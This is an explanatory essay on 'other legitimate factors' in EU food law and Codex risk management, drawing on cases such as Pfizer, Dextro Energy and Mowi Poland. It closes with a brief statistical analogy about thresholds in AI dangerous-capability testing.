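# "Other legitimate factors" in EU food law and value judgments in AI risk decisions

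## What the food law rule says and where it came from

Article 6(3) of the General Food Law sets out what officials in the European Union (EU) must consider when they decide what to do about a risk in food. The law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), lays down common principles for food legislation in the EU and its member states. It also created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives scientific advice on food risks, but risk managers decide what to do about them. The risk managers are chiefly the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, together with the EU's lawmakers and the national governments.

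Article 6(3) requires risk managers to take three things into account: the results of the scientific risk assessment, in particular EFSA's opinions; "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration", which officials usually shorten to "other legitimate factors"; and the precautionary principle, where the conditions in Article 7(1) are relevant. A duty to take something into account is weaker than a duty to follow it, and the article does not rank the three or specify how much weight each should get. The rule is of interest beyond food because officials in other fields, including artificial intelligence, must also decide how much risk to accept when the evidence cannot settle that question.

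### Risk analysis and its three parts

Article 6(1) makes risk analysis the basis of food law, except where the circumstances or the nature of the measure make it inappropriate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)716* (2000), which accompanied the draft law, points out, for example, that rules against misleading consumers need no scientific foundation.

Article 3 defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect caused by a hazard in food. Risk analysis has three connected parts: risk assessment, risk management and risk communication.

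Risk assessment is the scientific part, and it has four steps. *Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius* explains them more fully than the EU text does. It comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, from which the EU took much of its vocabulary. Suppose a pesticide leaves traces on apples. In hazard identification, assessors ask whether the substance can harm people at all. In hazard characterisation, they work out what kind of harm it does and, for a chemical, how the harm grows with the dose. In exposure assessment, they estimate how much of the substance people are likely to take in, from apples and from other sources. In risk characterisation, they combine these results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is in a given population, and they state the uncertainties. Article 6(2) requires assessors to do all this independently,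 objectively and transparently, based on the available scientific evidence.

Risk management starts from that estimate. Article 3(12) describes it as a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which officials weigh policy alternatives in consultation with interested parties, consider the assessment and other legitimate factors, and select controls "if need be". For the apples, they might ban the pesticide, lower the maximum residue limit (the most that may legally remain in the food), or leave things as they are. They can learn from the assessment roughly how much harm each choice would prevent, but not whether preventing that harm is worth a lost crop.

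Risk communication is the exchange of information among assessors, managers, businesses, researchers and consumers during both risk assessment and risk management. It includes explaining the grounds for a decision. A 2019 amendment added Article 8b, which calls for transparent information on how officials reached their decisions and which factors they considered.

### What counts as a legitimate factor

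Article 6(3) does not define the other factors. The closest thing to a list is in recital 19, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that give the reasons for it. There the legislators recognised that, in some cases, scientific risk assessment alone cannot supply all the information a decision needs. They named societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, and the feasibility of controls. The list is open-ended because it is introduced by the word "including".

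A recital helps courts to interpret the articles that follow it, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the operative provisions. Recital 19 therefore does not itself give officials the power to act on a factor such as tradition. They have to rely on Article 6(3), which requires the factor to be legitimate to the matter in hand and the decision to serve the general objectives of food law in Article 5.

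Those broad objectives are mainly to protect people's lives and health to a high standard and to safeguard consumers' interests, including fair dealing in the food trade. Food law must also take account, where appropriate, of animal health and welfare, plant health and the environment, and it must aim at the free movement of food within the EU. Most of the recital's factors fit this scheme. Feasibility serves health directly, because a limit can't protect people if no laboratory can measure it. Article 5 mentions the environment, and Article 1 mentions traditional products. Ethical concerns have less support, because Article 5 names no plainly ethical aim apart from animal welfare and fair dealing.

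The drafting history suggests that the Commission had mostly practical matters in mind. The European Commission (2000) had already included the recital in its proposal, as number 17. Its memorandum gave examples of what managers need to consider beyond the science: the feasibility of controlling a risk, the most effective point in the supply chain to act, the practical arrangements, the socio-economic effects and the environmental impact. The examples do not include ethics or tradition.

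### The precautionary principle

Precaution differs from the other factors, though the two are easy to confuse because both allow officials to go further than the established science. Article 7 deals with gaps in knowledge. It applies where officials have assessed the available information and identified a possible harmful effect on health, but scientific uncertainty persists. They may then adopt provisional measures while they wait for the information needed for a fuller risk assessment. A concern about animal welfare or cost can remain even when the science is complete.

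Article 7(2) limits precautionary measures. They must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires, and officials must review them within a reasonable period. Officials must also consider technical and economic feasibility and, again, other factors regarded as legitimate. These other factors can favour a milder measure as well as a stricter one.

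Both paragraphs of the article refer to the high level of health protection "chosen" in the Community (now the EU). The Regulation treats that level as a choice for public authorities to make.

### Why the EU separated advice from decision

Until the 1990s, food safety was mostly a side issue of the EU's agricultural policy and common market (Broberg 2008, *Transforming the European Community's Regulation of Food Safety*). A run of food scandals changed that. The most important were bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that can pass to people who eat contaminated beef, and the contamination of animal feed with dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. According to the memorandum of 2000, consumers and trading partners had lost confidence in the European institutions and in the authorities' ability to control the food supply.

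The European Commission began to repair its scientific advice in 1997 by reorganising its expert committees around excellence, transparency and independence. In its *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000), the Commission concluded that this was not enough. The committees had produced some 256 opinions since the reform but were struggling to keep up, and they had handled the dioxin crisis only by putting off other work. The White Paper therefore proposed a separate authority, legally independent of the EU institutions, which became EFSA.

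The Commission chose not to give the new authority power to regulate as well, for three reasons. Transferring regulatory power to an independent body might dilute democratic accountability. The Commission also needed to keep control of both lawmaking and inspection to carry out its duties under the EU treaties. And the treaties would have had to be amended to allow a regulatory authority of this kind. The last reason was a constraint rather than a principle, and the White Paper left open a later extension of the authority's powers. The accountability argument, however, rested on the view that legislation involves judgments based on both science and what the Commission called "a wider appreciation of the wishes and needs of society".

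The division protects scientists from pressure by ministers and industry, and stops them from making decisions they were not elected to make. Some scholars drew a further lesson from BSE. König (2009), in *Compatibility of the SAFE FOODS Risk Analysis Framework*, notes that governance needs input from several legitimate perspectives when uncertainty and stakes are high and values are involved. Passing the work cleanly from experts to officials does not guarantee that input.

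In recital 35, the legislators asked for a stronger link between risk assessors and risk managers, so they did not intend a complete separation. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* take the same position. They call for a "functional separation" to preserve scientific integrity, avoid confusion over roles and reduce conflicts of interest, but accept that assessors and managers have to talk. They also make the manager, not the assessor, responsible for resolving what uncertainty means for the decision. Whether assessors can keep values out of their own work is a separate and contested question.

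### The Codex version

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to write food standards that countries could share. Its statutes, reprinted in the Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014), give the food standards programme two substantive aims: protecting consumers' health and ensuring fair practices in the food trade. Governments do not have to adopt Codex standards, but the standards matter in trade disputes because a national food safety rule that conforms to them is presumed lawful under the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures. A country that wants a stricter rule has to justify it.

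That is the setting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, which members agreed in 1995. There are four:

1. Codex bases its standards on sound scientific analysis and evidence, after a thorough review of the relevant information.
2. In deciding on standards it also has regard, where appropriate, to other legitimate factors that bear on consumers' health or on fair practices in the food trade.
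3. Food labelling has an important part in furthering both of these aims.
4. Where members agree on how much health protection is necessary but differ about other considerations, a member may abstain from accepting the standard without necessarily blocking it.

The fourth statement gives Codex members a way to handle disagreement, but it has not always prevented conflict. In 2023, after years of debate, they voted on residue limits for the veterinary drug zilpaterol (Jukes, 2023, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*).

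The second statement did not define a legitimate factor or explain how to use one. In 2001 members added criteria. The most restrictive allows Codex to consider only factors that members can accept worldwide, or regionally for a regional standard. If consumers in a few countries object to a way of raising cattle, their objection may be legitimate in those countries and still have no place in a Codex standard. In a footnote, members warned against confusing whether a factor is legitimate nationally with whether it is acceptable internationally.

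Under the criteria, Codex bodies should also document, case by case, which other factors they considered and why they accepted them. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Review of the Statements of Principle on the Role of Science*, the committee that drafted the criteria meant this to apply whether or not the factor changed the outcome. Officials who discuss a sensitive factor therefore can't justify leaving it out of the record by saying it made no difference.

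Codex sets a higher standard of proof for economic and trade concerns, which members should support with quantifiable data. It may also consider whether a measure is feasible, especially for developing countries, and does not explicitly require figures for this. Using other factors must not create unjustified barriers to trade or change the scientific basis of risk analysis. For example, a government may ask for a looser limit because a strict one would ruin small producers, but it may not ask the assessors to find the substance less toxic.

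These texts have lasted. In 2019 the Codex Executive Committee drew up terms of reference for a sub-committee on applying the statements (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2019), but the summary of changes in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* lists no revision of the statements.

### Where the two doctrines part

The Codex definition of risk management and the one in Article 3(12) are almost identical until they mention the other factors. Codex limits these to factors relevant to consumers' health and fair trade practices. The EU definition uses only the phrase "other legitimate factors", and Article 6(3) ties the decision to the wider objectives of Article 5.

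In its White Paper of January 2000, the Commission still used the Codex formula, which tied the factors to health and fair trade, and wrote that they "can also be taken into account". Its examples, which included environmental considerations, animal welfare and sustainable agriculture, already fit that formula poorly. The final text of 2002 no longer had the tie to health and fair trade, and it used "shall" instead of "can".

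Meanwhile, the European Community was also trying to widen the Codex doctrine. When the committee debated the draft criteria, Sweden proposed on the Community's behalf that Codex might consider the environment, animal and plant health, and animal welfare, provided that international requirements or recommendations on them existed. Other delegations objected that this went beyond the Codex mandate and would create new trade barriers without improving consumers' health. The committee tried a vaguer compromise, could not agree on that either, and sent the paragraph to the full Commission in square brackets. The adopted criteria do not contain it. Article 5 of the General Food Law names the concerns on Sweden's list.

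The EU rule is more permissive than the Codex one, but there are reasons for the difference. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes standards for most of the world's governments, so it has good reason to admit only factors they can all accept. The EU has a common legislature and its own treaties, and can reasonably pursue aims that other countries do not share. Article 5(3) accordingly requires EU lawmakers to consider international standards, except where those would give a different level of protection from the one the EU has chosen. Codex would prefer governments to stay closer to its own formula. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007) advise them to consider other factors where these are relevant to health and fair trade, and to apply the 2001 criteria as far as they relate to national decisions.

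Codex and the EU take nearly opposite approaches to precaution. When there is evidence of a risk but the data are incomplete, Codex should not proceed to a standard, though it may consider a less strict text such as a code of practice. The EU may impose a binding measure in the same situation and revise it later.

In daily use, the greater difference may be that the EU rule constrains its users less than Codex does. Articles 5 to 7 don't require economic claims to be quantified, as Codex does, and their explicit limit on restricting trade applies only to precautionary measures. The closest EU equivalent to the Codex documentation requirements is the transparency duty in Article 8b, which was added seventeen years after the rule. An EU official who relies on an ethical or economic factor can therefore appeal to wider aims than a Codex delegate can, but has fewer written instructions on how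 to justify doing so. The EU courts have largely had to decide when the justification is sufficient.

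## How far officials may depart from scientific advice

The leading case on this question is *Pfizer* (2002), in which the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled on a ban that predates Article 6(3). National ministers had adopted the ban in 1998 under older legislation on animal feed. Later disputes depend on the same division of labour between scientists and public authorities that the court described in *Pfizer*.

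### Pfizer and the authority of scientists

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed so that animals would gain weight faster and eat less. From the 1970s many scientists warned that resistance to these drugs could pass from animals to people and make related medicines less effective. Denmark took emergency measures against one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence. The committee found too little evidence to establish a risk and did not advise withdrawing the drug. The Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, still banned it, along with three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued, accusing the institutions of pursuing "zero risk" and acting from political expediency.

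The court upheld the ban. Weimer and Pisani (2016), in *Expertise as Justification*, quote the central sentence of the judgment: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The court reasoned that experts have no democratic mandate and bear no political responsibility, whereas the EU executive answers to elected bodies such as the European Parliament. A committee's opinion therefore does not bind the institutions unless legislation makes it binding.

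The court attached conditions to this freedom. Its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), says that officials may not act on mere conjecture or aim for zero risk. They must obtain scientific advice before they act, even where no law requires it, unless they have an equivalent scientific basis. Before rejecting that advice, they must examine the whole case carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning. The judgment itself adds that their reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion they reject.

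These conditions make *Pfizer* a narrower precedent than its famous sentence suggests. The ban was a health measure, and the court held that the institutions could justify their different view by the protection of health alone. The institutions had read uncertain evidence more cautiously than their advisers did, without weighing cost, ethics or the environment against the science.

### Dextro Energy and the glucose claims

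*Dextro Energy* is a better test of the other factors, because the Commission accepted EFSA's science and still refused to authorise the health claims. Dextro Energy, a German company, sells tablets made almost entirely of glucose, a sugar. Under the EU's 2006 regulation on nutrition and health claims, a label may carry a health claim only if it is on an authorised list. In 2011 Dextro applied for five claims, among them that glucose "supports normal physical activity" and "contributes to normal muscle function". EFSA gave a favourable opinion, concluding that the evidence established a cause-and-effect link between eating glucose and the body's normal production of energy.

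NutraIngredients' *EU court backs Commission ban of five glucose health claims* (2016) reports that, after EFSA's 2012 opinion on the five claims, some member states worried about what they would tell consumers about sugar. The Commission refused all five in January 2015, with the agreement of the member states' representatives. It thought the claims would encourage people to eat more sugar when national and international authorities were advising them to eat less. It also considered allowing the claims with conditions or warnings, but concluded that the message would still confuse people. The Commission's justification, as Lexgo's *EU court rejects glucose related health claims* summarises it, closely follows recital 19 of the General Food Law on the limits of scientific risk assessment.

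The company argued that its claims were neither ambiguous nor misleading, but the General Court disagreed in March 2016. The court's press release, *The General Court confirms that a number of health claims relating to glucose* (2016), describes EFSA's sole task as checking the evidence and the wording. The Commission's task was to manage the risk, which required it to consider EU legislation and other legitimate factors. The claims highlighted what glucose does for energy metabolism and left out the dangers of eating more sugar, so the Commission could find them misleading even though each was scientifically sound. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in June 2017 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms that a number of health claims relating to glucose*, 2017).

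The Commission's departure from the science seems to have been small. EFSA had assessed whether glucose has the effects the claims describe, while the Commission had to decide whether it was wise to print those claims on a packet. It refused them because of generally accepted principles of nutrition, which are themselves scientific advice, and the tablets stayed on sale. The case establishes that officials can refuse to authorise a scientifically correct statement, but it leaves open whether they could have done so for a reason unrelated to health.

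The court's reasoning is weakest on the intended audience. It based its analysis on the average consumer, although three of the five claims targeted healthy, active people used to endurance training, for whom general advice to cut down on sugar is less obviously right.

### Residue limits that protect bees

In 2023 the Commission used maximum residue limits for two neonicotinoid insecticides, clothianidin and thiamethoxam, for a purpose unrelated to consumer safety. EFSA had concluded that the existing limits, including several taken from Codex, were safe for EU consumers. In separate assessments in 2018, it found that outdoor use posed unacceptable risks to bees, or that the data could not exclude such risks. The EU restricted both substances to permanent greenhouses that year, and their approvals expired in 2019. Farmers outside the EU could still spray them outdoors and sell the crops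 in the EU.

The European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2023/334* (2023) closed that route by cutting every residue limit for the two substances to the lowest level that laboratories can measure. This was the first time the EU had lowered residue limits to address the decline of pollinators, according to the European Commission's *Commission Daily News* (2023).

The argument in the recitals depends on how regulators set a residue limit. They start from good agricultural practice, meaning the way farmers need to apply the pesticide, rather than from the largest amount a person could safely eat. They then work out what residue that practice leaves and check that it is safe. The Commission reasoned that a practice which harms bees is no longer acceptable, so a limit derived from it no longer has a basis. It added that pollinators are declining worldwide and that protecting them only inside the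 EU would not reverse the decline. It also wanted to avoid moving the harm from European farms to the places where imported food is grown.

The recitals rely on Article 14(2) of the EU's pesticide residue law, Regulation 396/2005, as the legal ground, rather than on Article 6(3). Article 14(2) has its own list of factors, including others relevant to the matter. The recitals use Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies, to interpret that provision. They cite Article 5 of the General Food Law for the broader aims. The health claims regulation also has its own clause on other legitimate factors. In practice, officials often use the general rule through a sector law that repeats it, and the sector law can make a particular factor easier to defend.

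The new limits have applied to both imports and food from the EU since 7 March 2026. Goods produced in the EU or imported before that date are still subject to the old limits. The Commission allowed three years so that farmers abroad would have at least two growing seasons to adapt. Exporters can still apply for an import tolerance, a special limit for imported food, but the burden is on them to show that the pesticide use in question is safe for pollinators.

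The limits are much stricter than consumer safety required, but the Commission did not overrule EFSA. It followed EFSA's advice on bees and treated the advice on consumers as only one factor in its decision.

### Mowi Poland and the missing assessment

The Commission lost in court when it tried to do without an assessment. Processors cool smoked salmon fillets to between −7 °C and −14 °C so that they slice cleanly, a step they call stiffening. In December 2023 the Commission adopted a rule limiting stiffening to 96 hours. It said that long stiffening lowered the quality of the fish and that some producers were misleading consumers into thinking the salmon had never been frozen (Food Safety News, *EU fish rule annulled after court verdict*, 2025). Processors objected that they often needed as much as two weeks (SeafoodSource, *EU narrows processors time limit for salmon stiffening*).

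Mowi Poland, a salmon processor, asked the General Court to annul the cap. Article 13 of the EU's hygiene regulation for food of animal origin requires the Commission to consult EFSA on any matter that could significantly affect public health, and the Commission had not done so. The Commission argued that the cap merely clarified existing law and did not concern a matter with a significant effect on health. Richie, in *Mowi Poland v European Commission*, shows that the Commission undermined its second argument by also telling the judges that Mowi's reading of the law would let "manifestly dangerous" products reach consumers. The court took this as evidence that the effect on health was significant.

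The court annulled the cap on 24 September 2025. It found that no binding law had set a time limit, so the Commission had created a new obligation. ALTIUS's *Food Hygiene for Fish* (2025) explains that a letter from EFSA's executive director did not help the Commission, because EFSA's job is to give scientific advice, not to interpret the law. The judges did not rule on Mowi's other arguments, including its complaint that the cap was disproportionate, or decide whether preventing consumers from being misled would have justified a time limit.

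Consumer deception is an ordinary concern of food law, and the Commission could legitimately weigh it, but not as a substitute for an assessment that the legislation required. The General Court had been more lenient in *Alpharma*, the companion case to *Pfizer*, where it upheld the ban on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc although no committee had given an opinion on that drug. The institutions in that case already had research on other antibiotics of the same class. The Commission had no comparable basis for 96 hours, and the legislation expressly required it to ask for scientific advice.

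Richie writes that the Commission had begun no new consultation, but EFSA has since taken up the question. By July 2026 its experts were drafting an opinion on stiffened, cold-smoked salmon, with a model of how the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* grows during 30 days of chilled storage, according to EFSA's *5th Working Group meeting on fish storage predictive modelling* (2026). This work could lead to a new, properly assessed time limit, which might be longer or shorter than the one the court struck down.

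### Why national governments have less room

EU institutions made all of these decisions. National officials are risk managers too, but they have to justify their decisions under EU rules that already apply. *Different Actors, Different Factors* (Szajkowska, 2011) compares the two levels by examining how strictly the EU courts review each. It starts from the premise that an authority's room to consider other factors depends on how much discretion the law gives it.

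The treaty provisions in her analysis give national governments little room to set stricter rules. Once the EU has harmonised a subject, a member state may keep an existing stricter rule only for major needs, such as health, or to protect the environment or the working environment. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to its territory. The region of Upper Austria failed that test when it tried to ban genetically modified crops, and the EU courts upheld the Commission's refusal. Poland also failed, although it cited the expectations of Polish society, its many small farms and the interest in organic production. An EU legislator could have weighed all of those concerns under Article 6(3).

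Since 2015 a directive has allowed member states to restrict cultivation of these crops for reasons such as socio-economic impact, land use or public policy, provided that the reasons do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. EU institutions already had this freedom, but national governments needed legislation to gain it.

Governments have a stronger case when they can argue from the science. Denmark kept stricter limits than the EU on nitrites, which preserve cured meat but can form nitrosamines, some of which cause cancer. The Commission refused to allow this in 1999, but the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in 2003 because the Commission had not taken proper account of a scientific committee's doubts about the EU limits. The Court accepted that a member state may assess a health risk differently from the EU legislature.

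### The Codex vote on zilpaterol

The EU lost an argument about other factors at the Codex Alimentarius Commission over zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle grow faster. Codex's expert committee on veterinary drug residues had proposed limits for the drug, such as 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, and at the late 2023 session members agreed almost unanimously that the underlying assessment was sound. In the debate that followed, Thailand and some others thought the limits covered too few of the organs that their people eat, but the main dispute was about whether Codex should have any standard for a drug whose purpose is to promote growth (Leprêtre, 2024).

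The EU does not allow growth promoters and said it would not accept meat from animals that had received them. Supporters of the limits answered that such national bans lay outside the Codex mandate. Some developing countries that did not permit the drug wanted limits anyway, so that they could check imported meat. The United Kingdom proposed a footnote under which countries would trade meat from treated animals only by mutual agreement, but FAO and WHO lawyers generally advised against footnotes about how members had adopted a standard.

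Members could not reach consensus, so they voted twice. They advanced the limits to the final step by 86 votes to 51 and adopted them by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions each time. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* reports that China, which had voted against, called the outcome a failure of Codex and of its principle of consensus. The objectors can keep their own bans because Codex standards are voluntary, but they could not get Codex to accept a widely held objection to a farming method as a reason to have no standard.

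At the same session, members considered draft guidance, with a decision tree, for this situation, in which members accept the science but disagree about other matters. They could not agree on whether to allow footnotes, and some found the term "abstention from acceptance" unclear. They paused the work until committee chairs had more experience applying the draft, which remained available in the meantime. They also confirmed that the project would not reopen the statements of principle.

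### Whose interests the other factors serve

Critics of the EU rule fear that it mostly helps those who already have influence. Article 6(3) does not limit how much weight officials may give to economic or political considerations, and the two often reinforce each other, since a minister who worries about jobs may be listening to the companies that a ban would hurt. Technical language can also hide economic assumptions. One proposed remedy is a separate authority that would assess economic, social and ethical factors and publish a non-binding opinion on them, much as EFSA does on the science. Officials would then consider both opinions before deciding. However, economic and political arguments are hard to separate from a decision that is itself political, and another unelected body might make it less clear who is responsible.

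The decided cases give this fear little direct support. In *Pfizer*, *Dextro Energy* and the pesticide regulation, the authorities were stricter than the relevant safety advice called for, and businesses bore the cost. The cap in *Mowi Poland* would also have been stricter than the earlier law, but a business defeated it by demanding more scientific evidence.

But court cases are a poor sample of departures from scientific advice, because a company has a strong reason to sue over a ban, while a consumer who suffers slightly from a lenient rule may never hear of it. EU law also makes it hard for consumers to sue, since private applicants generally have to show that a measure concerns them directly and often individually. Officials do sometimes depart from advice by being more lenient. When the EU tightened its rules on nitrites in 2006, it made exceptions for some traditional products because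 the Commission considered it impossible to control how much curing salt the meat absorbed. Denmark replied that the original dose can be very large without this showing in the residue left in the meat. Szajkowska notes that the Commission let Denmark keep its stricter rules, at first for two years.

One argument for weighing other factors openly is that officials will weigh them anyway. Weimer and Pisani observe that EU decision-makers still justify decisions on risk almost entirely in scientific terms, despite widespread agreement that science alone cannot justify them. Paskalev (2012) objects that "science-based" regulation in practice makes public authorities defer to obscure expert bodies with even less legitimacy than the regulators. Under what Weimer and Pisani call the deliberative model, the Commission may depart from EFSA's opinion and rely on social or ethical concerns, but it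 must give reasons. EFSA must be frank about the gaps in its knowledge, and the courts check the quality of the process. Weimer and Pisani concede that this model sacrifices some legal certainty, may expect too much of deliberation and could leave room for arbitrary decisions.

Judging by these cases, openness is the better safeguard. In *Dextro Energy* the Commission named the factor it relied on, so the company could contest it and two courts could examine it. In *Mowi Poland*, neither the regulation nor its explanatory memorandum gave a scientific basis for the 96 hours, and the Commission defended the figure in court as a consensus among producers. If the Commission had published that explanation with its proposal, other processors, consumer groups and EFSA could have questioned the figure before it became law.

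## Where value judgments enter a risk assessment

The food law rule assumes that assessors can finish the science before officials weigh anything else. In the Joint Research Centre's *Science in Trade Disputes Related to Potential Risks* (2004), Erik Millstone and colleagues call this the "decisionist" model. They interviewed officials and scientific advisers in Europe and the United States and found that it was the prevailing view. They object that assessors must make value judgments of their own before they can report any result.

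In the example of the pesticide on apples, assessors have to choose whether to count only well-established harms or also suspected ones, how far to trust a study in rats, and whether to base the estimate on an average adult or on a toddler who eats a lot of apples. Each of these choices affects the estimated risk. Officials then choose whether to ban the pesticide, which doesn't affect the estimate. So a rough way to tell judgments inside an assessment from judgments about what to do with it is to check whether a different choice would change the estimate. The difference matters because judgments inside the assessment reach officials as part of a scientific finding, which makes them harder to recognize as choices than a ban.

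### The dispute over bovine somatotropin

Bovine somatotropin (bST) is a growth hormone that cows produce naturally. The United States allows farmers to inject cows with a genetically engineered version to raise milk yields, but the EU does not. According to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015), milk from treated cows contains more IGF-1, another growth hormone, which is linked to a higher risk of cancer.

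JECFA, the FAO/WHO expert committee that assesses veterinary drugs for Codex, advised in 1993 and 1998 that bST needed neither an acceptable daily intake nor a residue limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1999) judged milk from treated cows safe for all consumers, including infants, and saw no need for more data on exposure. Deciding whether the existing data are enough requires a value judgment about how sure to be before exposing infants.

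European assessors considered a wider range of effects. Before the EU's temporary ban on the hormone expired at the end of 1999, the European Commission asked one scientific committee about the hormone's "direct and indirect" effects on public health, and another about udder infections (mastitis) and the welfare of the cows. The health committee found signs of a possible hazard but could not reliably estimate how likely or how severe the harm would be. The animal welfare committee was much firmer, concluding that the hormone increased foot disorders, mastitis and reproductive problems, and often caused unnecessary pain. EU policymakers relied on that finding to ban the hormone indefinitely.

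JECFA and the FDA knew about the mastitis but set it aside because they understood their task as assessing only harm to people who consume the milk, and US officials classed it as a welfare problem that farmers could manage. In the Joint Research Centre study, Millstone and colleagues conclude that equally sound committees can disagree because they are answering different questions. This explains the disagreement about the cows better than the one about consumers, because both sides did examine the safety of the milk but seem to have differed mainly over how much uncertainty to tolerate.

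More science did not end the dispute. In 1997 Codex members voted to suspend adoption of the draft standard while JECFA re-examined the data and members considered the other legitimate factors, according to a committee report published by the FAO. The draft had reached the last step of the Codex procedure in 1995 and was still there when the US Department of Agriculture reported on the 2012 session. Opponents cited animal welfare and possible antimicrobial resistance, and the United States replied that these concerns were outside the Codex mandate (USDA, 2012). But resistance also endangers people, because resistant bacteria may spread to humans if farmers use more antibiotics to treat mastitis. Assessors can leave out this risk only if they count direct effects alone. Members asked JECFA for a third review, but in July 2015 they again did not adopt the standard, DairyReporter reported.

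### What the experts had already decided

While Codex was debating the other factors, Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, argued that some already influenced the scientific advice. Its paper *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) maintained that JECFA's advice on bST almost certainly rested on more than evidence. The experts had to decide which risks fell within their scope, how deeply to examine each, how to treat uncertainty and when to call a risk "significant". Their backgrounds could also affect which evidence they found credible, so the federation wanted academics and scientists who worked with consumer groups to join those from government and industry.

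JECFA had not yet published its full report, so Consumers International could name the judgments that any such committee has to make but could not show how JECFA had made them. The federation was also a party to the dispute, having published a case against the hormone the year before.

Its general point has independent support, though. It quoted a 1983 US National Research Council report in which experts discussed choices such as whether to extrapolate the effects of a dose from the best estimate or from the upper confidence limit. They observed that a scientist may see such a choice as informed scientific judgment, while a regulator sees it as a decision about how cautious to be.

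JECFA also recommends residue limits, which is part of risk management. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), summarising the federation's position, objected that a residue limit sets an acceptable level of risk. TACD (2006) added that expert bodies often treat a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety.

An expert consultation convened by the FAO later sorted the value judgments in risk assessment into three types. "Internal dynamics" covers choices that the work itself requires. For example, assessors of genetically modified foods can estimate the chance of harm across all the genetic modifications that scientists make, or only across those meant for food. The two estimates can differ considerably, although the biology is the same. "External pressures and demands" come from interested parties who want assumptions that favour their case. Assessors have to resist this pressure, but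 the same parties may have information that would improve the assessment. "Transparency" concerns those who lack the technical expertise to find the value judgments in a complex assessment, including many developing countries. The last two are perhaps better described as reasons why internal judgments can go wrong unnoticed than as types of judgment.

The experts at the FAO consultation thought risk assessment should be rigorous and impartial but could not be value-free. They also thought most of the value judgments were uncontroversial, since specialists and others usually agree on what counts as safe food. Disagreement is more likely over new technologies, new production processes and newly identified hazards.

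### The case for separation

If assessors cannot avoid value judgments, it is less obvious why they should work apart from officials. Vareman and Persson (2010), in *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?*, identify two aims of the separation: risk management should serve society's goals and needs, and political views should not influence the assessment of facts. The second aim is the stronger argument, since a minister who wants to keep a product on sale would rather have assessors report a low risk than have to defend that decision when they report a high one.

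Vareman and Persson doubt that separating risk assessment from risk management also separates the values involved. They compared a model example of good science with a risk assessment and concluded that both involve the same kinds of values, including some from outside science. Critics had long complained that the separation leaves experts to make these value judgments out of reach of the people affected. The comparison undermines the claim that assessment is free of outside values, but it does not mean that ministers should sit on scientific committees, because a committee can take instructions about which harms to look for and still read the evidence independently.

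### Setting the judgments in advance

Codex addresses this by having risk managers give such instructions, which it calls a risk assessment policy, before the assessment begins. Hartley and Pearce (2014), in *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science*, quote the Codex definition: "documented guidelines on the choice of options and associated judgments" for use at decision points in the assessment. Managers are supposed to consult the assessors and other interested parties when they write the policy.

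For bST, a policy could have specified whether assessors should consider mastitis and antimicrobial resistance, which studies they needed and how they should treat gaps in the evidence. Because nobody knows the result before the assessment, managers who set the policy then have less opportunity to pick assumptions that produce the answer they want. Millstone and colleagues expected trade disputes to become rarer if countries could agree on such policies. Where countries could not agree, their rules might continue to differ for legitimate reasons.

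Codex members, including the EU, unanimously accepted in 2007 that risk managers are responsible for setting risk assessment policy, but Millstone (2026) argues that these policies often remain implicit and are taken for science. Hartley and Pearce give the example of EFSA, which writes guidance on how to assess products and publishes it as scientific opinion. When EFSA consulted the public in 2012 on guidance for genetically modified animals, it announced that it would not consider comments on policy outside its remit. EFSA was right that policy is not its job, but under the Codex principles the Commission should have settled the policy questions itself, with the public's help.

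A policy also cannot cover every judgment in advance, and experts disagree about how uniform it should be. Some in the FAO discussion favoured standard assumptions for all assessments. Others would adapt them, for instance by estimating exposure more cautiously where the public distrusts the organisation doing the assessment. Adjusting the estimate for distrust seems a mistake, because officials can respond to distrust openly by choosing a stricter limit.

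### Two successes in a hundred

AI developers face the same problem when they test whether a model can do something dangerous. Suppose a developer has decided not to release a model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 5% of the time. In 100 test runs, the model succeeds twice, so it passes with a measured rate of 2%. But 100 runs are a small sample, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to about 7%, so the model fails if the developer goes by the upper end.

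The upper end is the true success rate at which two or fewer successes in 100 runs would occur only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 7%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, testers would see two or fewer successes in about 12% of such batches. Whether that is too great a chance of clearing a model at the limit depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model compared with holding back a harmless one, which the data can't determine. For chemicals, the National Research Council had raised the same choice between a best estimate and an upper limit.

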